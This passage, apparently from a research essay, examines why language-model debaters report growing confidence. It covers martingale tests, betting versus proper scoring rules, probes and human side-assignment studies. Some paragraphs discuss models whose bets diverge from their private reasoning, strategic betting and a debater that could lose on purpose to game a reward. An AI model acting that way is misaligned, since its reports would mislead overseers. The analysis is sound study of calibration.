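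Prasad and Nguyen call this pattern "anti-Bayesian" because, they say, opposing views should moderate extreme confidence. That isn't quite what Bayesian reasoning implies. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a prior, a probability held before the evidence arrives, and revises it by the rules of probability. A calibrated debater that is 90 percent confident shouldn't expect to become less confident after reading the other side, because it has already allowed for the other side having arguments.

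Their conclusion still holds for debaters that begin too confident. Suppose debaters open at 73 percent but win only half the time, and that they interpret the speeches correctly. The evidence might then move the eventual winners up to an average of 80 and the eventual losers down to 54. This is consistent with the martingale property from the debaters' point of view, because they expect to win 73 percent of the time, and 0.73 × 80 + 0.27 × 54 is about 73. But only half of them win, so the average report falls to 67. More generally, any debater that starts too high and reads the evidence correctly should on average come down. A bad prior can therefore explain the high opening reports but not the rise. If the numbers were meant as probabilities, the debaters must also have misjudged what the speeches implied about their chances.

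### A uniform rise and entrenchment

Beliefs can violate the martingale property in more than one way. In a uniform rise, estimates go up by about the same amount wherever they started, so debaters at 40 and 80 percent might move to 50 and 90. In entrenchment, the direction of the change depends on the starting belief. A person who starts at 80 percent moves to 90, while one who starts at 20 moves to 10, and both become more certain of what they already thought.

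Prasad and Nguyen's results look more like a uniform rise. In the standard self-debates, confidence rose by an average of 11.3 points among the five models with the highest opening confidence and 11.0 points among the other five. In the cross-model debates, it rose more among the less confident half, by 12.4 points compared with 8.2. Ten averages are too few to rule out some entrenchment, but the rise clearly wasn't limited to models that started out confident.

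To measure entrenchment, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, fitted a straight line relating the change in a belief to its starting value:

Δ*b* = β₀ + β₁ × *b* + error

The Martingale Score is the slope, β₁. It is positive if high beliefs tend to rise more than low ones, and negative if they tend to rise less. A rational reasoner has a slope of zero, but a slope of zero doesn't prove rationality. If a model's confidence rose by 10 points in every debate, its slope would also be zero, because the whole rise would be in the constant, β₀.

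He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. Another model, usually GPT-4o, read each step and estimated the probability of a given answer. The score was positive in 51 of the 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. A score of 0.1 means that if the starting belief is 10 points higher, the change in a single step is on average one point higher. Telling the models to question their own views barely reduced the scores. In the forecasting tasks, set-ups with scores further from zero tended to predict less accurately.

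In the debates, scores were positive in all 18 set-ups on paper decisions and 17 of 18 on contested opinions, but in only six of 18 on forecasts, and none of the forecast scores differed clearly from zero. In a comparison that controlled for the model, the prompt and the type of question, He and colleagues found less entrenchment in debates than in step-by-step reasoning. This doesn't conflict with the rise in confidence in the 2025 experiment, because He and colleagues measured how likely an outside reader thought an answer was after reading both sides, and didn't ask the debaters whether they expected to win.

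In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (September 2026) found that models overreacted to new results, the opposite of entrenchment. They asked five more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to find the best combination of ingredients for a chemical reaction, protein or material. In each of ten rounds, a model chose a batch of experiments and received the results from existing data. A second model read the first model's reasoning and estimated how likely the first model thought each ingredient was to belong to the best combination. On all six datasets in this part of the study, the models' beliefs moved too far and tended to move back, and the first update was about three times as large as the later ones. The pattern remained when Akke and colleagues inferred the beliefs from the models' choices instead of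 their reasoning.

They also found that errors in measuring a belief lower the Martingale Score. If one reading is too high, the next will probably be lower, which looks like a retreat even if the belief hasn't changed. In a simulation with a perfectly rational reasoner, the uncorrected score was −0.035 and their corrected version was almost exactly zero. The overreaction they report remained after this correction. If He and colleagues' readings contained similar errors, independent from one step to the next, their positive scores were too low, and correcting them would strengthen the finding of entrenchment. Akke and colleagues regard the two results as complementary because He and colleagues' models mostly reasoned without new data, while their own received new data every round.

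A second test in the biochemical study would be better at detecting a steady rise in a debater's confidence. The economists Augenblick and Rabin showed that the squared changes in a rational reasoner's belief add up, on average, to the reduction in its uncertainty. For a debater with confidence *p*, uncertainty can be measured as *p*(1 − *p*). When the debater in the example moves from 50 to 65 percent, the squared change is 0.15², or 0.0225, and its uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.2275. When a debater climbs from 73 to 78 and then 83 percent, the squared changes total only 0.005, while its uncertainty falls by 0.056, about eleven times as much. A rational debater's confidence could climb this way in one debate, but it would fall sharply in others.

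Akke and colleagues' data could not have shown all the probabilities rising, because the probabilities of alternative ingredients had to add up to 100 percent. In the 2025 experiment, the two debaters gave their numbers separately, and the numbers did not have to add up to 100.

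## Whether the reported number is a belief

A reported confidence of 80 is overconfident only if it is a probability. Prasad and Nguyen asked for the number as a bet, from a model that had been told to argue one side and had just written a speech for it. A high number could come from the model's belief about the verdict, but it could also come from the bet's payoff, the assigned role or habit.

### Four readings of an 80

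A reported confidence of 80 is most naturally read as an estimate of the chance of winning. An estimate can be badly wrong, but it should respond to information about the odds and should not depend on who will see it or what reward it brings.

A bet chosen for its payoff depends on the odds on offer, so a gambler who gives a horse a 60 percent chance of winning won't necessarily stake 60 percent of her money. If the debaters chose their numbers this way, a new payoff rule would change the numbers even if the speeches stayed the same.

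The model could also be reporting high confidence because it is playing an advocate. A barrister who tells the jury that her case is overwhelming isn't forecasting the verdict, and a model instructed to win an argument may stay in that role when someone asks how the argument is going. If so, its reported confidence would be high whichever side it was assigned, change little after a good rebuttal, and drop once the experimenter asked it to set the role aside.

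A reported confidence of 80 may also be a habitual number, one that tends to follow questions about confidence. Habitual numbers would be round, cluster on a few values and vary little with the motion or the opponent. A report can also have more than one origin. For example, a model might form an estimate, raise it to suit its role and round the result.

The 2025 results rule out the simplest kind of habit, always giving the same number, because o3-mini dropped to 50 when the prompt gave the odds as even. But the models do seem to answer in multiples of five out of habit. Each model's opening average in a self-debate condition comes from twelve reports, and 29 of the 30 published averages could come from twelve multiples of five. The exception is Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50.1 in the condition that stated the odds. If the models had used the whole scale, only about one average in four would have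 fitted this pattern.

The models must therefore have chosen nearly all of these numbers from a scale with steps of five. People round their estimates too, so the models may also have been rounding an underlying estimate. In the standard self-debates, the average rose by 5 or 6 points a round, which is only about one step on that scale.

### What the betting rule rewards

The appendix to Prasad and Nguyen's paper gives a payoff rule for the bets. The winner of the debate receives its own bet and its opponent's, and the loser forfeits its bet. This rule is ambiguous because the winner's own bet could be either its returned stake or an additional gain.

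Suppose a debater has probability *p* of winning and bets *b* against an opponent that bets *c*. If the winner gets its own bet back and takes the opponent's, as in poker, the debater gains *c* by winning and loses *b* by losing. Its expected return is *pc* − (1 − *p*)*b*. Unless the debater is certain to win, this falls as *b* rises, so its best bet is 0 even if it has a 95 percent chance of winning.

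If the winner's own bet counts as a gain, winning brings *b* + *c*, and the expected return is

*p*(*b* + *c*) − (1 − *p*)*b* = (2*p* − 1)*b* + *pc*

The debater has no control over *c*, so only the first term affects its decision. That term grows with *b* whenever *p* is above one half, so the best bet is 100 whether *p* is 51 percent or 99 percent. Below one half the best bet is 0, and at exactly one half every bet has the same expected return. Under either version of the rule, a debater with a 60 percent chance of winning has no reason to answer 60.

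Some other payoffs do favor accurate reports. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) defines a scoring rule as strictly proper if reporting the true probability gives a higher expected score than any other report, whatever that probability is. The standard example is the Brier score with its sign reversed, so that a smaller squared error scores higher. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a close variant as a reward to train models to state how sure they are of their answers. In a debate, this variant gives a score of 2*rw* − *r*², where *r* is the report as a fraction and *w* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If *p* is the true probability of winning, the expected score is 2*rp* − *r*², which equals *p*² − (*r* − *p*)², so any gap between *r* and *p* lowers it.

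The following table gives the expected return for a debater who has a 60 percent chance of winning and whose opponent bets 70. The quadratic payments are multiplied by 100.

| Report | Own bet returned | Own bet as a gain | Quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| 50 | 22 | 52 | 35 |
| 60 | 18 | 54 | 36 |
| 80 | 10 | 58 | 32 |
| 100 | 2 | 62 | 20 |

Only the quadratic rule gives its highest expected score for a report of 60. Its incentive is weak close to the truth, since reporting 50 lowers the expected score by just one point, but large exaggerations lower it much more.

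Researchers who pay human participants can use a simple payment rule to encourage honest confidence reports. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), participants answered questions and stated their confidence in each answer. For one randomly chosen question, a computer drew a number between 0 and 1. If the number was below the stated confidence, the participant won $5 for a correct answer. Otherwise, the participant won $5 with a probability equal to the number drawn. Someone who is 60 percent sure but claims 80 percent hurts her odds whenever the number falls between 0.6 and 0.8, because she gets her 60 percent chance of being correct instead of a lottery with a higher chance of winning.

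A debater can choose to lose, a complication that quizzes mostly lack. If only the accuracy of its report were rewarded, a debater with a 30 percent chance of winning could argue badly on purpose, report 0 and collect the maximum score. The formula 2*rw* − *r*² removes this incentive because it equals one point for winning minus the squared error of the report. A debater that honestly reports its chance of winning, *p*, expects a score of *p*², which grows with *p*. Not every proper scoring rule works this way. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) compares the Brier score with a logarithmic one, each combined with a reward for correct answers. Under the logarithmic score, a model can sometimes score higher with an answer that is less likely to be right. A debater rewarded this way would do better by losing for certain than by contesting an even debate.

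### Whether the payoff explains the numbers

The betting rule could influence the debaters only if it was in their prompts, and their answers don't look like attempts to maximise its payoff. Such attempts would have produced bets of 0 or 100, but most opening answers lay between 50 and 80, and the cross-model closing reports clustered around 83. In an even self-debate, a debater maximising its payoff would either have no preference between bets or bet nothing, and neither explains why the average rose from 64 to 75.

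A risk-averse bettor might choose a number between the extremes, but that number would not be a probability either. Under the Kelly criterion, a gambler who places many even-money bets and wants her money to grow as fast as possible should stake a fraction 2*p* − 1 of it each time, where *p* is her chance of winning. A stake of 73 out of 100 would then imply a chance of 86.5 percent. If the debaters had bet this way, they would have been even more overconfident than their reports suggest.

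Later experiments give further reason to doubt that models choose such numbers for their payoff. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models either answer a question or abstain. A correct answer earned one point, an abstention earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost the number of points stated in the prompt. With a penalty of λ points, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50 percent for a penalty of 1 and 99 percent for a penalty of 100.

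Wang and colleagues varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100. The models' stated confidence hardly changed, as it should if the estimates are honest, since the penalty doesn't affect how likely an answer is to be right. But the models kept answering almost every question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5 nano stated an average confidence of 51 percent when the penalty was 10 or more. Its choices to answer or abstain matched the best policy for its stated confidence only 19 percent of the time. An explicit instruction to use the stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

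These were quizzes, and a model might treat a bet on a debate differently. Still, if penalties of 100 points did not change stated confidence, an ambiguous betting rule is unlikely to have raised it by 20 or 30 points.

Announcing a proper scoring rule may have little effect on the probabilities a model reports. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, 2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt announcing that answers would be scored by squared error. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, answers differed between the two prompts about as much as they did between repeats of the ordinary one. Llama 4 Scout's answers changed considerably more. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 might have been honest already, or they might have ignored the announcement. Yamin and colleagues point out that economists can assume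 human participants want more money, but it is hard to justify a similar assumption about a model or to make a promised reward credible to it.

A scoring rule has more effect when researchers use it in training, because the reward then changes the model itself. Scoring the answers only afterwards, as *ConfidenceBench* (2026) does with the Brier score, measures calibration but gives the model no incentive. The prompt can still matter. *ConfidenceBench* asks for a probability and explains that 25 is the right answer for someone guessing among four options. An equivalent prompt for debaters would ask for a probability rather than a bet and explain that 50 means an even contest.

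### Private reasoning and the bets

Prasad and Nguyen also compared the bets with the debaters' reasoning, which their opponents did not see. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the ten debaters, rated whether each bet matched the reasoning. It rated between 83 and 94 percent of bets as aligned and between 3 and 12 percent as higher than the reasoning supported.

Overbetting on this scale is too rare to explain the high averages. If 12 percent of the bets were overbets and each was 50 points too high, they would add 6 points to the average, but the closing average across models was 33 points above 50. Most of the excess must therefore come from bets that the evaluator considered consistent with the reasoning, so the debaters' private assessments were usually optimistic too.

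Prasad and Nguyen infer from the mismatches that stated reasoning may be unfaithful, meaning it may not reflect the process that produced the answer. The ratings are only weak evidence for this, because the evaluator has to decide what number a paragraph implies, and a phrase like "a solid advantage" could fit 65 or 85. An evaluator that misjudged one bet in ten would find 90 percent alignment even if every bet matched its reasoning. Ratings from people, or from several models working independently, would show how much of the mismatch comes from the evaluator.

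If a debater's reasoning and its bet really do express different levels of confidence, at least one of them is inaccurate, but the mismatch doesn't show which. Agreement between them also doesn't show that they reflect the model's actual confidence. A model that describes its position as strong and then gives a high number may just be continuing in the same tone, and both could be part of its role as an advocate.

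The paper also includes two examples of strategic betting, where the number served a purpose in the contest and was not simply an estimate. These are better evidence for the payoff reading than for unfaithful reasoning. A reader can recognise a bet as strategic only if the private reasoning reveals the strategy, in which case the reasoning truthfully explains the bet. However, the strategy undermines the use of the bet as a probability. Two selected examples show that models sometimes bet this way, but not how often, and the high rate of alignment suggests that it was uncommon.

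### Public and private reports

In the public self-debates, where the opponent could see a debater's reported confidence, average confidence stayed within about a point of the average in the standard self-debates. A debater performing for its opponent should have changed its number, perhaps raising it to bluff or lowering it to seem reasonable.

Opposite changes could have cancelled out, since the opening averages of individual models moved in both directions. Six models reported confidence 1 to 6 points higher in public, three reported confidence 5 to 9 points lower, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average was the same in both conditions. GPT-4o mini had the largest increase and Gemini 2.0 Flash the largest decrease. Each average comes from only twelve reports, so differences of this size could easily be chance. They are poor evidence that some models overstated their confidence in public while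 others understated it.

All this assumes that the public prompt only implied even odds, as described in the main text. If the debaters instead received the appendix version, which states the odds, the public debates should be compared with the private debates that also gave the odds as 50 percent. Public reports would then be 13.5 points higher after the opening speech and 17 points higher after the final one, which would be strong evidence that the models inflated their numbers for an audience.

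Even if the main text is right, similar public and private numbers are evidence against a performance for the opponent, but they don't rule out that the model is playing the role of advocate. A model that stays in character whenever its instructions assign it a side would report the same number even if only the experimenter could see it.

### What would count as a belief

People who report probabilities may also be exaggerating, guessing or saying what they think the listener wants to hear. Since nobody can observe their beliefs directly, economists often judge a method of eliciting beliefs by how well the answers predict what people do. Yamin and colleagues apply the same idea to language models, proposing that a stated probability describes a belief if it captures all the information the model has that is relevant to its decision, and if the model's decisions shift systematically as the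 probability changes. This leaves open whether believing something involves more than using it in this way.

The researchers tested the conditions on four medical diagnosis tasks. In one conversation, a model estimated the probability that a patient had a medical condition. In a separate conversation, it saw the same evidence and chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The researchers checked whether this decision helped predict if the patient actually had the condition, after accounting for the stated probability. If it did, the model had used information in its decision that it left out of the number.

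In all 16 combinations of model and task, adding the model's decision to its stated probability improved predictions of the patient's condition at least slightly. The improvement was usually small for the stronger models. It reduced the error by about 5 or 6 percent on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout. Decisions clearly moved in the expected direction with the stated probability in nine combinations and clearly violated the expected pattern in one.

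This result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' apparently less favourable finding that models ignore their own confidence, because the experiments varied different things. A model can become readier to diagnose heart disease as its stated probability rises, as it would if the number were a belief. The same model can still fail to become more cautious when mistakes have worse consequences, and in that respect its number doesn't work like a belief.

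Neither experiment tested a model that had a side to defend, and nobody appears to have published such tests on debaters that estimate their chances of winning. The 2025 experiment gave the debaters no decision that would reveal a belief in this sense, since they couldn't change sides or concede, and the jury didn't see the bets. An experimenter could add such a decision by copying the debate into a separate conversation and offering the debater a settlement of 60 points immediately, or 100 points if it wins. If its reported 80 guides its decisions, a debater that tries to maximize its expected points should refuse the 60. If debaters that report 80 tend to accept the settlement in debates they go on to lose, they have information about their chances that their reports leave out.

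A simpler test is to ask for an estimate outside the role. A fresh copy of the model, with no assigned side, would read the same speeches and estimate each side's chance of winning. Suppose it gives both sides 50% while the debaters give themselves 80%. The debaters might be performing confidence as part of the role, or being assigned a side might have changed their judgment. To distinguish these, the experimenter could ask a debater to set its role aside and estimate again, with its speeches still in the conversation. If its answer drops to 50%, the 80% was probably part of the role. If it stays at 80%, the change in judgment may be real, although the model may also have failed to leave the role.

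Asking a model to be neutral can itself lead it to answer 50 by default, which would look like an honest estimate in any evenly matched debate. The test therefore needs some lopsided debates, such as ones between a strong and a weak debater, where accurate answers would be closer to 80 and 20 and a default answer of 50 would be wrong.

The remaining approach examines the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text, instead of its words. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to predict some fact from these activations. Yamin and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes distinguished true claims from false ones. For debates, researchers could train a probe to predict the verdict from the activations of a model that reads the speeches without being assigned a side, then apply it to a debater. If the probe predicted defeat while the debater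 reported a confidence of 80, the debater's activations would contain information that its reported number did not reflect.

Such a result would still need careful interpretation, because researchers train a probe by supplying the correct answers, so it may find information in the activations that the model never uses. Wang and colleagues also note that the companies behind many leading models restrict access to the models' activations and to the probabilities of the words they generate. Of the ten models in the 2025 experiment, those with openly published weights, such as Gemma 3 27B and QwQ-32B, would be the easiest to test this way.

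## What happens to people who are assigned a side

Researchers can pay people for accurate answers, which makes it easier to test in people than in language models whether arguing a side changes what the debater believes. In several experiments, researchers randomly assigned each person a side to argue, then compared how the two sides judged the same question. A side-assignment effect is the difference in a debater's judgment caused by having one side rather than the other. If preparing or making the case leads the debater to believe it, psychologists call this self-persuasion.

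Comparing people who chose their sides would not isolate the effect of being assigned one. Research suggests that lawyers are too confident in their clients' cases, but as Eigen and Listokin (2012) point out in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, lawyers often choose their field, side, firm and clients. A lawyer who represents only employers may have sympathised with employers before she took her first case. Assigning sides at random gives both sides the same mix of opinions on average, so if they later disagree about the facts by more than chance would explain, the assignment caused the disagreement. It helps if participants know that the assignment was random, because someone who thinks the experimenter gave her the stronger case has a sensible reason to favour it.

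### Debaters at four tournaments

In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied debating competitions, which already assign sides at random. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, two in person in Munich and Rotterdam in 2019 and two online in 2020 and 2021. Most of the debaters were students, with more than two years of debating experience on average.

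Each debate had two teams of two people on each side of the motion. After hearing the motion, the debaters had 15 minutes to prepare, without research, and then debated for about an hour. They filled in one survey between the preparation and the first speech, and another after the last speech but before they learned the result. A survey at the start of the tournament had recorded their factual beliefs before they knew the motions or their sides.

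The surveys measured debaters' factual beliefs, confidence and attitudes. To measure factual beliefs, they asked debaters for the probability that a statement helpful to one side was true. For a motion regretting the EU's introduction of free movement, the statement was about how many British respondents to a 2018 poll saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area, Europe's zone without internal border checks. To measure confidence, the surveys asked for the probability that the proposition would win at least half of the other simultaneous debates on the same motion. Because this excluded the debaters' own debate, their answers reflected the strength of the case and not their own skill. To measure attitudes, the surveys asked debaters to divide up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and one whose work suited one side of the motion.

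Debaters could win a cash prize for answering the first two questions accurately, and their chance of winning fell with the squared error of their answer. This is a proper scoring rule, unlike the betting rule for the language models.

At the start of the tournament, the two sides' factual beliefs were almost identical. After 15 minutes of preparation, proposition debaters rated the facts that favoured the motion 7.2 percentage points more likely than opposition debaters did. They also rated the proposition's chance of winning the parallel debates 5.9 points higher. Both gaps are about a quarter of a standard deviation. The gap in donations was only a tenth of a step on a nine-step scale, too small to distinguish from zero. It was larger at the in-person tournaments and absent online. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that online debaters rushed the charity question, which was the last and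 most complicated in the survey.

### Before the debate or during it

The two sides therefore already differed in their factual beliefs and confidence before anyone gave a speech. The hour of debate that followed did little to change the gaps, as these estimates show.

| Measure | Before the debate | After the debate | Estimated change | Standard error of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs (points) | 7.2 | 5.1 | −2.2 | 2.0 |
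| Confidence, online tournaments (points) | 6.9 | 7.9 | +1.1 | 1.2 |
| Donations (steps) | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.13 | 0.13 |

The changes come from a separate calculation, so they don't exactly match the differences between the columns. None is clearly distinguishable from zero. Schwardmann and colleagues also present a graph in which the confidence gap widens from about 6 points before the debate to about 8 after it. The first figure covers all four tournaments, but the second covers only the two online ones, because the others didn't include a question about confidence after the debate. The gap at the online tournaments was already 6.9 points before the debate, so this mismatch accounts for about half of the apparent widening. The rest is the change of about 1 point in the table.

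The experiment could have missed a modest change. The data are compatible with the gap in confidence having narrowed by up to about 1 point or widened by up to about 3.5. The researchers had a 79 percent chance of detecting a halving of the gap in factual beliefs.

Debaters at the online tournaments took in some of each other's arguments. After debating, they could list an average of 3.5 arguments for the opposing side, up from 2.8, and the share of arguments that favoured their own side fell from 57.0 to 54.5 percent. Political disagreement also seems to have shrunk. Debaters whose politics matched the proposition's rated facts favourable to it as more probable than other debaters did, by 4.6 points before the debate and 1.4 points afterwards, although both estimates are imprecise. Many of these debaters had just argued against their own politics. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that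 disagreement persists through a debate when the debater's task keeps reinforcing it.

The effect also outlasted the debate. Schwardmann and colleagues report that a gap of 4.1 points in factual beliefs remained on the second day of the online tournaments, after the debaters had argued other motions. The debaters had answered the same questions before the tournament began, so a wish to look consistent would have pulled them back towards their original answers.

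### Money and experience

Schwardmann and colleagues describe the effects as robust to a tenfold rise in incentives, but their evidence for this is stronger for factual beliefs than for confidence. At the online tournaments, they randomly offered prizes of 5 or 50 euros. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 points to 5.0, but the estimate is too uncertain to show whether the larger prize made a difference.

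Even the larger prize gave debaters little reason to avoid small exaggerations. A debater who overstates her true estimate by 3 points, about half the confidence gap, lowers her chance of winning by 0.03², or 0.09 percentage points. This reduces the expected value of a 50-euro prize by less than 5 cents. Exaggerating by 20 points would reduce it by 2 euros. The result is therefore better evidence against a few debaters deliberately exaggerating a lot than against many exaggerating slightly.

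Experience reduced the bias in debaters' factual beliefs but not in their confidence. Debaters with more than the median experience showed a gap of about 4 points in factual beliefs, compared with 10 points among the rest, but the gap in confidence was about 6 points in both groups. Schwardmann and colleagues also asked the online tournament judges, who were experienced members of the debating community, to predict both sides' answers. The judges predicted a confidence gap of 7.7 points, close to the actual 7.2 in that comparison.

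### Predicting one's own success

The tournament surveys asked about other people's debates, whereas the language models predicted their own. *A Test of Confidence Enhanced Performance* (Meer and Van Wesep, 2007) is a closer match because it compares US college debaters' predictions of their own success with the results of their rounds. The paper tests a theory by the economists Compte and Postlewaite that some overconfidence persists because confidence improves performance, which can outweigh the harm from the bad decisions it causes.

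Meer and Van Wesep distinguished a debater's bias, the average difference between prediction and outcome, from the size of the debater's errors. Their theory implies that experience should reduce the errors but not necessarily the bias, and they found that experienced debaters' predictions became more accurate but remained overconfident. The theory explains why overconfidence might benefit a debater, but overconfidence is still inaccurate for debaters as a group, since one side's gain is the other's loss.

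Prasad and Nguyen cite this study for an average prediction of about 65 percent, with a standard deviation of 35 points. The study's abstract gives neither figure, so both come from their citation. An average of 65 would be close to the models' opening average of 64.1 in the standard self-debates and below their 72.9 in the cross-model debates. Predictions between 0 and 100 can average 65 with a standard deviation of 35 only if some of them are below 50, so some debaters must have expected to lose. The models' closing reports in the cross-model debates varied much less, with a standard deviation of 10, and none was below 50.

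Meer and Van Wesep compared debaters with different amounts of experience, so their results concern how overconfidence changes over a debating career. They don't show whether a debater grows more confident from one speech to the next.

### Plaintiffs, defendants and advocates

Legal experiments have found larger effects than the debating tournaments. In 1993, George Loewenstein and colleagues assigned 160 participants to one side or the other of a fictitious lawsuit. According to Schwardmann and colleagues' review of such experiments, participants on the plaintiff's side predicted a judge's award $14,527 higher than those on the defendant's side predicted, and the settlement they considered fair was $17,710 higher.

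In a 1995 experiment with 94 participants, Linda Babcock and colleagues told some participants which side they were on before they read the case and others only afterwards. Opponents who knew their sides while reading disagreed more about the fair settlement and the judge's likely decision. All the participants had a side by the time they answered, so the difference must have come from how they read the evidence. Schwardmann and colleagues calculated that the effect in a 2019 replication was 0.39 standard deviations for the predicted decision and 0.65 for the fair settlement.

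These participants stood in for the parties to a dispute, but a debater is more like a lawyer, who argues for someone else. Over two years, Eigen and Listokin studied students at four US law schools who competed in moot courts, which are practice hearings of invented or simplified cases. After the competition, the students overwhelmingly thought that the law favoured the side they had drawn. Spamann, discussing the study, notes that they had spent a median of over 30 hours on the case. They were therefore still biased after ample opportunity to find the weak points in their own argument.

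In *Extension*, Spamann (2020) randomly assigned law students to represent one side of a legal argument in class. Within 40 minutes, their predictions of the decision were substantially biased towards that side. He reminded some of them that predicting a decision requires a more neutral view than arguing for one, but the reminder did not reduce the bias.

Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that their average effect is about a fifth of the average in seven laboratory studies, including the two lawsuit experiments. They suggest two reasons for the smaller effect besides the setting. Journals are more likely to publish large effects, and laboratory researchers may design their cases to leave plenty of room for bias. Debating motions are supposed to be balanced, but Schwardmann and colleagues did not choose them for how strongly they would divide people.

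### Why having a side changes judgment

The most direct explanation is that debaters search selectively for arguments. A debater with 15 minutes to prepare has good reason to spend most of that time on her own case. Her judgment becomes biased if she later forgets that she searched harder on one side and treats the arguments she found as a fair sample. In the survey before the debate, debaters listed almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 44 percent of the confidence gap but only 14 percent of the gap in factual beliefs, and the second figure is not clearly above zero.

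Those percentages depend on the assumption that nothing else affects both the arguments debaters find and the beliefs they report. A debater who already sympathised with her assigned side might find more arguments for it and also rate its chances higher, without the first causing the second. Even if the estimates are right, much of the effect comes from something other than the arguments debaters find.

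Another possibility is that believing one's case makes it easier to persuade others. William von Hippel and Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves partly because a sincere speaker shows fewer signs of doubt. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found support for each step of this account in an experiment on overconfidence. Participants were more likely to overestimate their own performance if they expected to have to persuade others. When they could look for information about their performance, they searched in ways likely to produce good news. The extra confidence made them more persuasive.

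Evidence from debates and moot courts is mixed on whether confidence in an assigned side goes with better performance. At the tournaments, judges gave slightly higher scores to debaters whose beliefs already suited the side they drew, but the relationship was weak and could be due to chance. Eigen and Listokin, by contrast, found that legal writing instructors gave lower marks to more overconfident students. Overconfidence may not have caused the lower marks, because a student who fails to see the strength of the opposing case will probably both write a worse argument and feel surer of winning. The tournament comparison is less open to this objection because it used beliefs recorded before the random draw, though its result is statistically much weaker.

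People may also support their side out of loyalty to the role, or because they don't want to admit defeat in front of a researcher. Their answers would then be biased even if their beliefs were not. Several results suggest that this is not the whole explanation. Debaters acknowledged more opposing arguments after the debate than before it, and the gap in factual beliefs was still there the next day, when they no longer had a side to defend. Spamann's reminder to be neutral should also have helped if the students had simply been speaking as advocates. Loyalty could still play a smaller part, especially since the debaters had so little to lose by exaggerating slightly.

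### Comparing people and models

Tournament debaters and language models both favoured their own side before hearing the opposition. The two sides' confidence in their own cases added up to about 106 percent at the tournaments, taking the opposition's confidence as 100 minus the chance it gave the proposition. The models' opening reports in the standard self-debates added up to 128 percent. The debaters had already prepared their cases when they answered the surveys, so the surveys, like the 2025 experiment, can't separate the effect of learning one's side from the effect of preparing the case.

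The totals are not directly comparable, because the tournament debaters were predicting which side would win the majority of many debates. A small advantage in each debate adds up to a larger one overall. If the proposition has a 52 percent chance in each of 15 independent debates, it has about a 56 percent chance of winning most of them. The 6-point gap could therefore reflect a smaller disagreement about who would win a single debate. On the other hand, the question left out any belief debaters had that they were better than their opponents, which a model's report about its own debate can include.

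Models and people differed more strikingly in how their confidence changed during the debate. In the standard self-debates, the models' combined reported confidence rose by 22 points between the opening and final speeches. At the online tournaments, the equivalent total for people rose by about 1 point, and the data are hard to reconcile with a rise of more than 3.5. People assigned a side at random start out too favourable to it, but there is no good evidence that an hour of debate makes them more so.

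The timing of the last measurement may account for part of this difference. The tournament debaters had heard every speech when they answered the second survey, while each model made its final report before reading its opponent's final speech. People might also have been more confident right after speaking and less confident once the other side had replied, but two surveys an hour apart could not detect this. A closer comparison would ask human debaters to estimate their own chance of winning after each speech, on the same schedule as the models. Researchers could also ask models the tournament question, which was how likely their side is to win most other debates on the same motion. This would help separate the models' confidence in their case from their confidence in their own performance.

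## Why models on both sides grow more confident

An explanation of the 2025 results has to cover both why debaters were already confident before reading anything from the other side and why their confidence then rose. A cause that acts equally strongly throughout a debate could explain the high first report but not the rise. Prasad and Nguyen list nine possible causes, all drawn from earlier research on people or models, but they did not design their experiment to decide between them. The main candidates are a general tendency to report high numbers, the wording of the prompts, giving too little weight to the opponent's arguments, models preferring their own text, and being assigned a side.

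### A general lean towards high numbers

Language models tend to report high confidence even when they have no side to defend. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, five models answered 10,000 reasoning problems. Their stated confidence mostly averaged above 90 percent, although some models were much less accurate than others.

The way developers train these models seems to contribute. They first train a model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six openly available models before and after this further training, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and found that calibration error grew by an average of 13 percentage points. They cite work by Leng and colleagues suggesting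 that this happens because reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during the further training, often score confident answers higher whether or not they are correct.

Training on human preferences can't be the whole explanation, because base models also state percentages that are too high. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a percentage for each of the four options in turn, average calibration errors were between 17 and 52 points for the base models and between 41 and 71 points for the fully trained models in their usual chat format.

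A model that tends to give high numbers would also give a high number for its opponent's chance of winning. Prasad and Nguyen did not ask for that number, and they did not test base models. This tendency could explain why most opening reports were well above 50, but not why confidence then rose. They note that the average opening report across models, about 73, is close to the 70 percent that people associate with words like "probably", and suggest that models may favor such a number. If so, confidence should have stayed near 70, but it rose to 83.

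### What the prompts asked debaters to write

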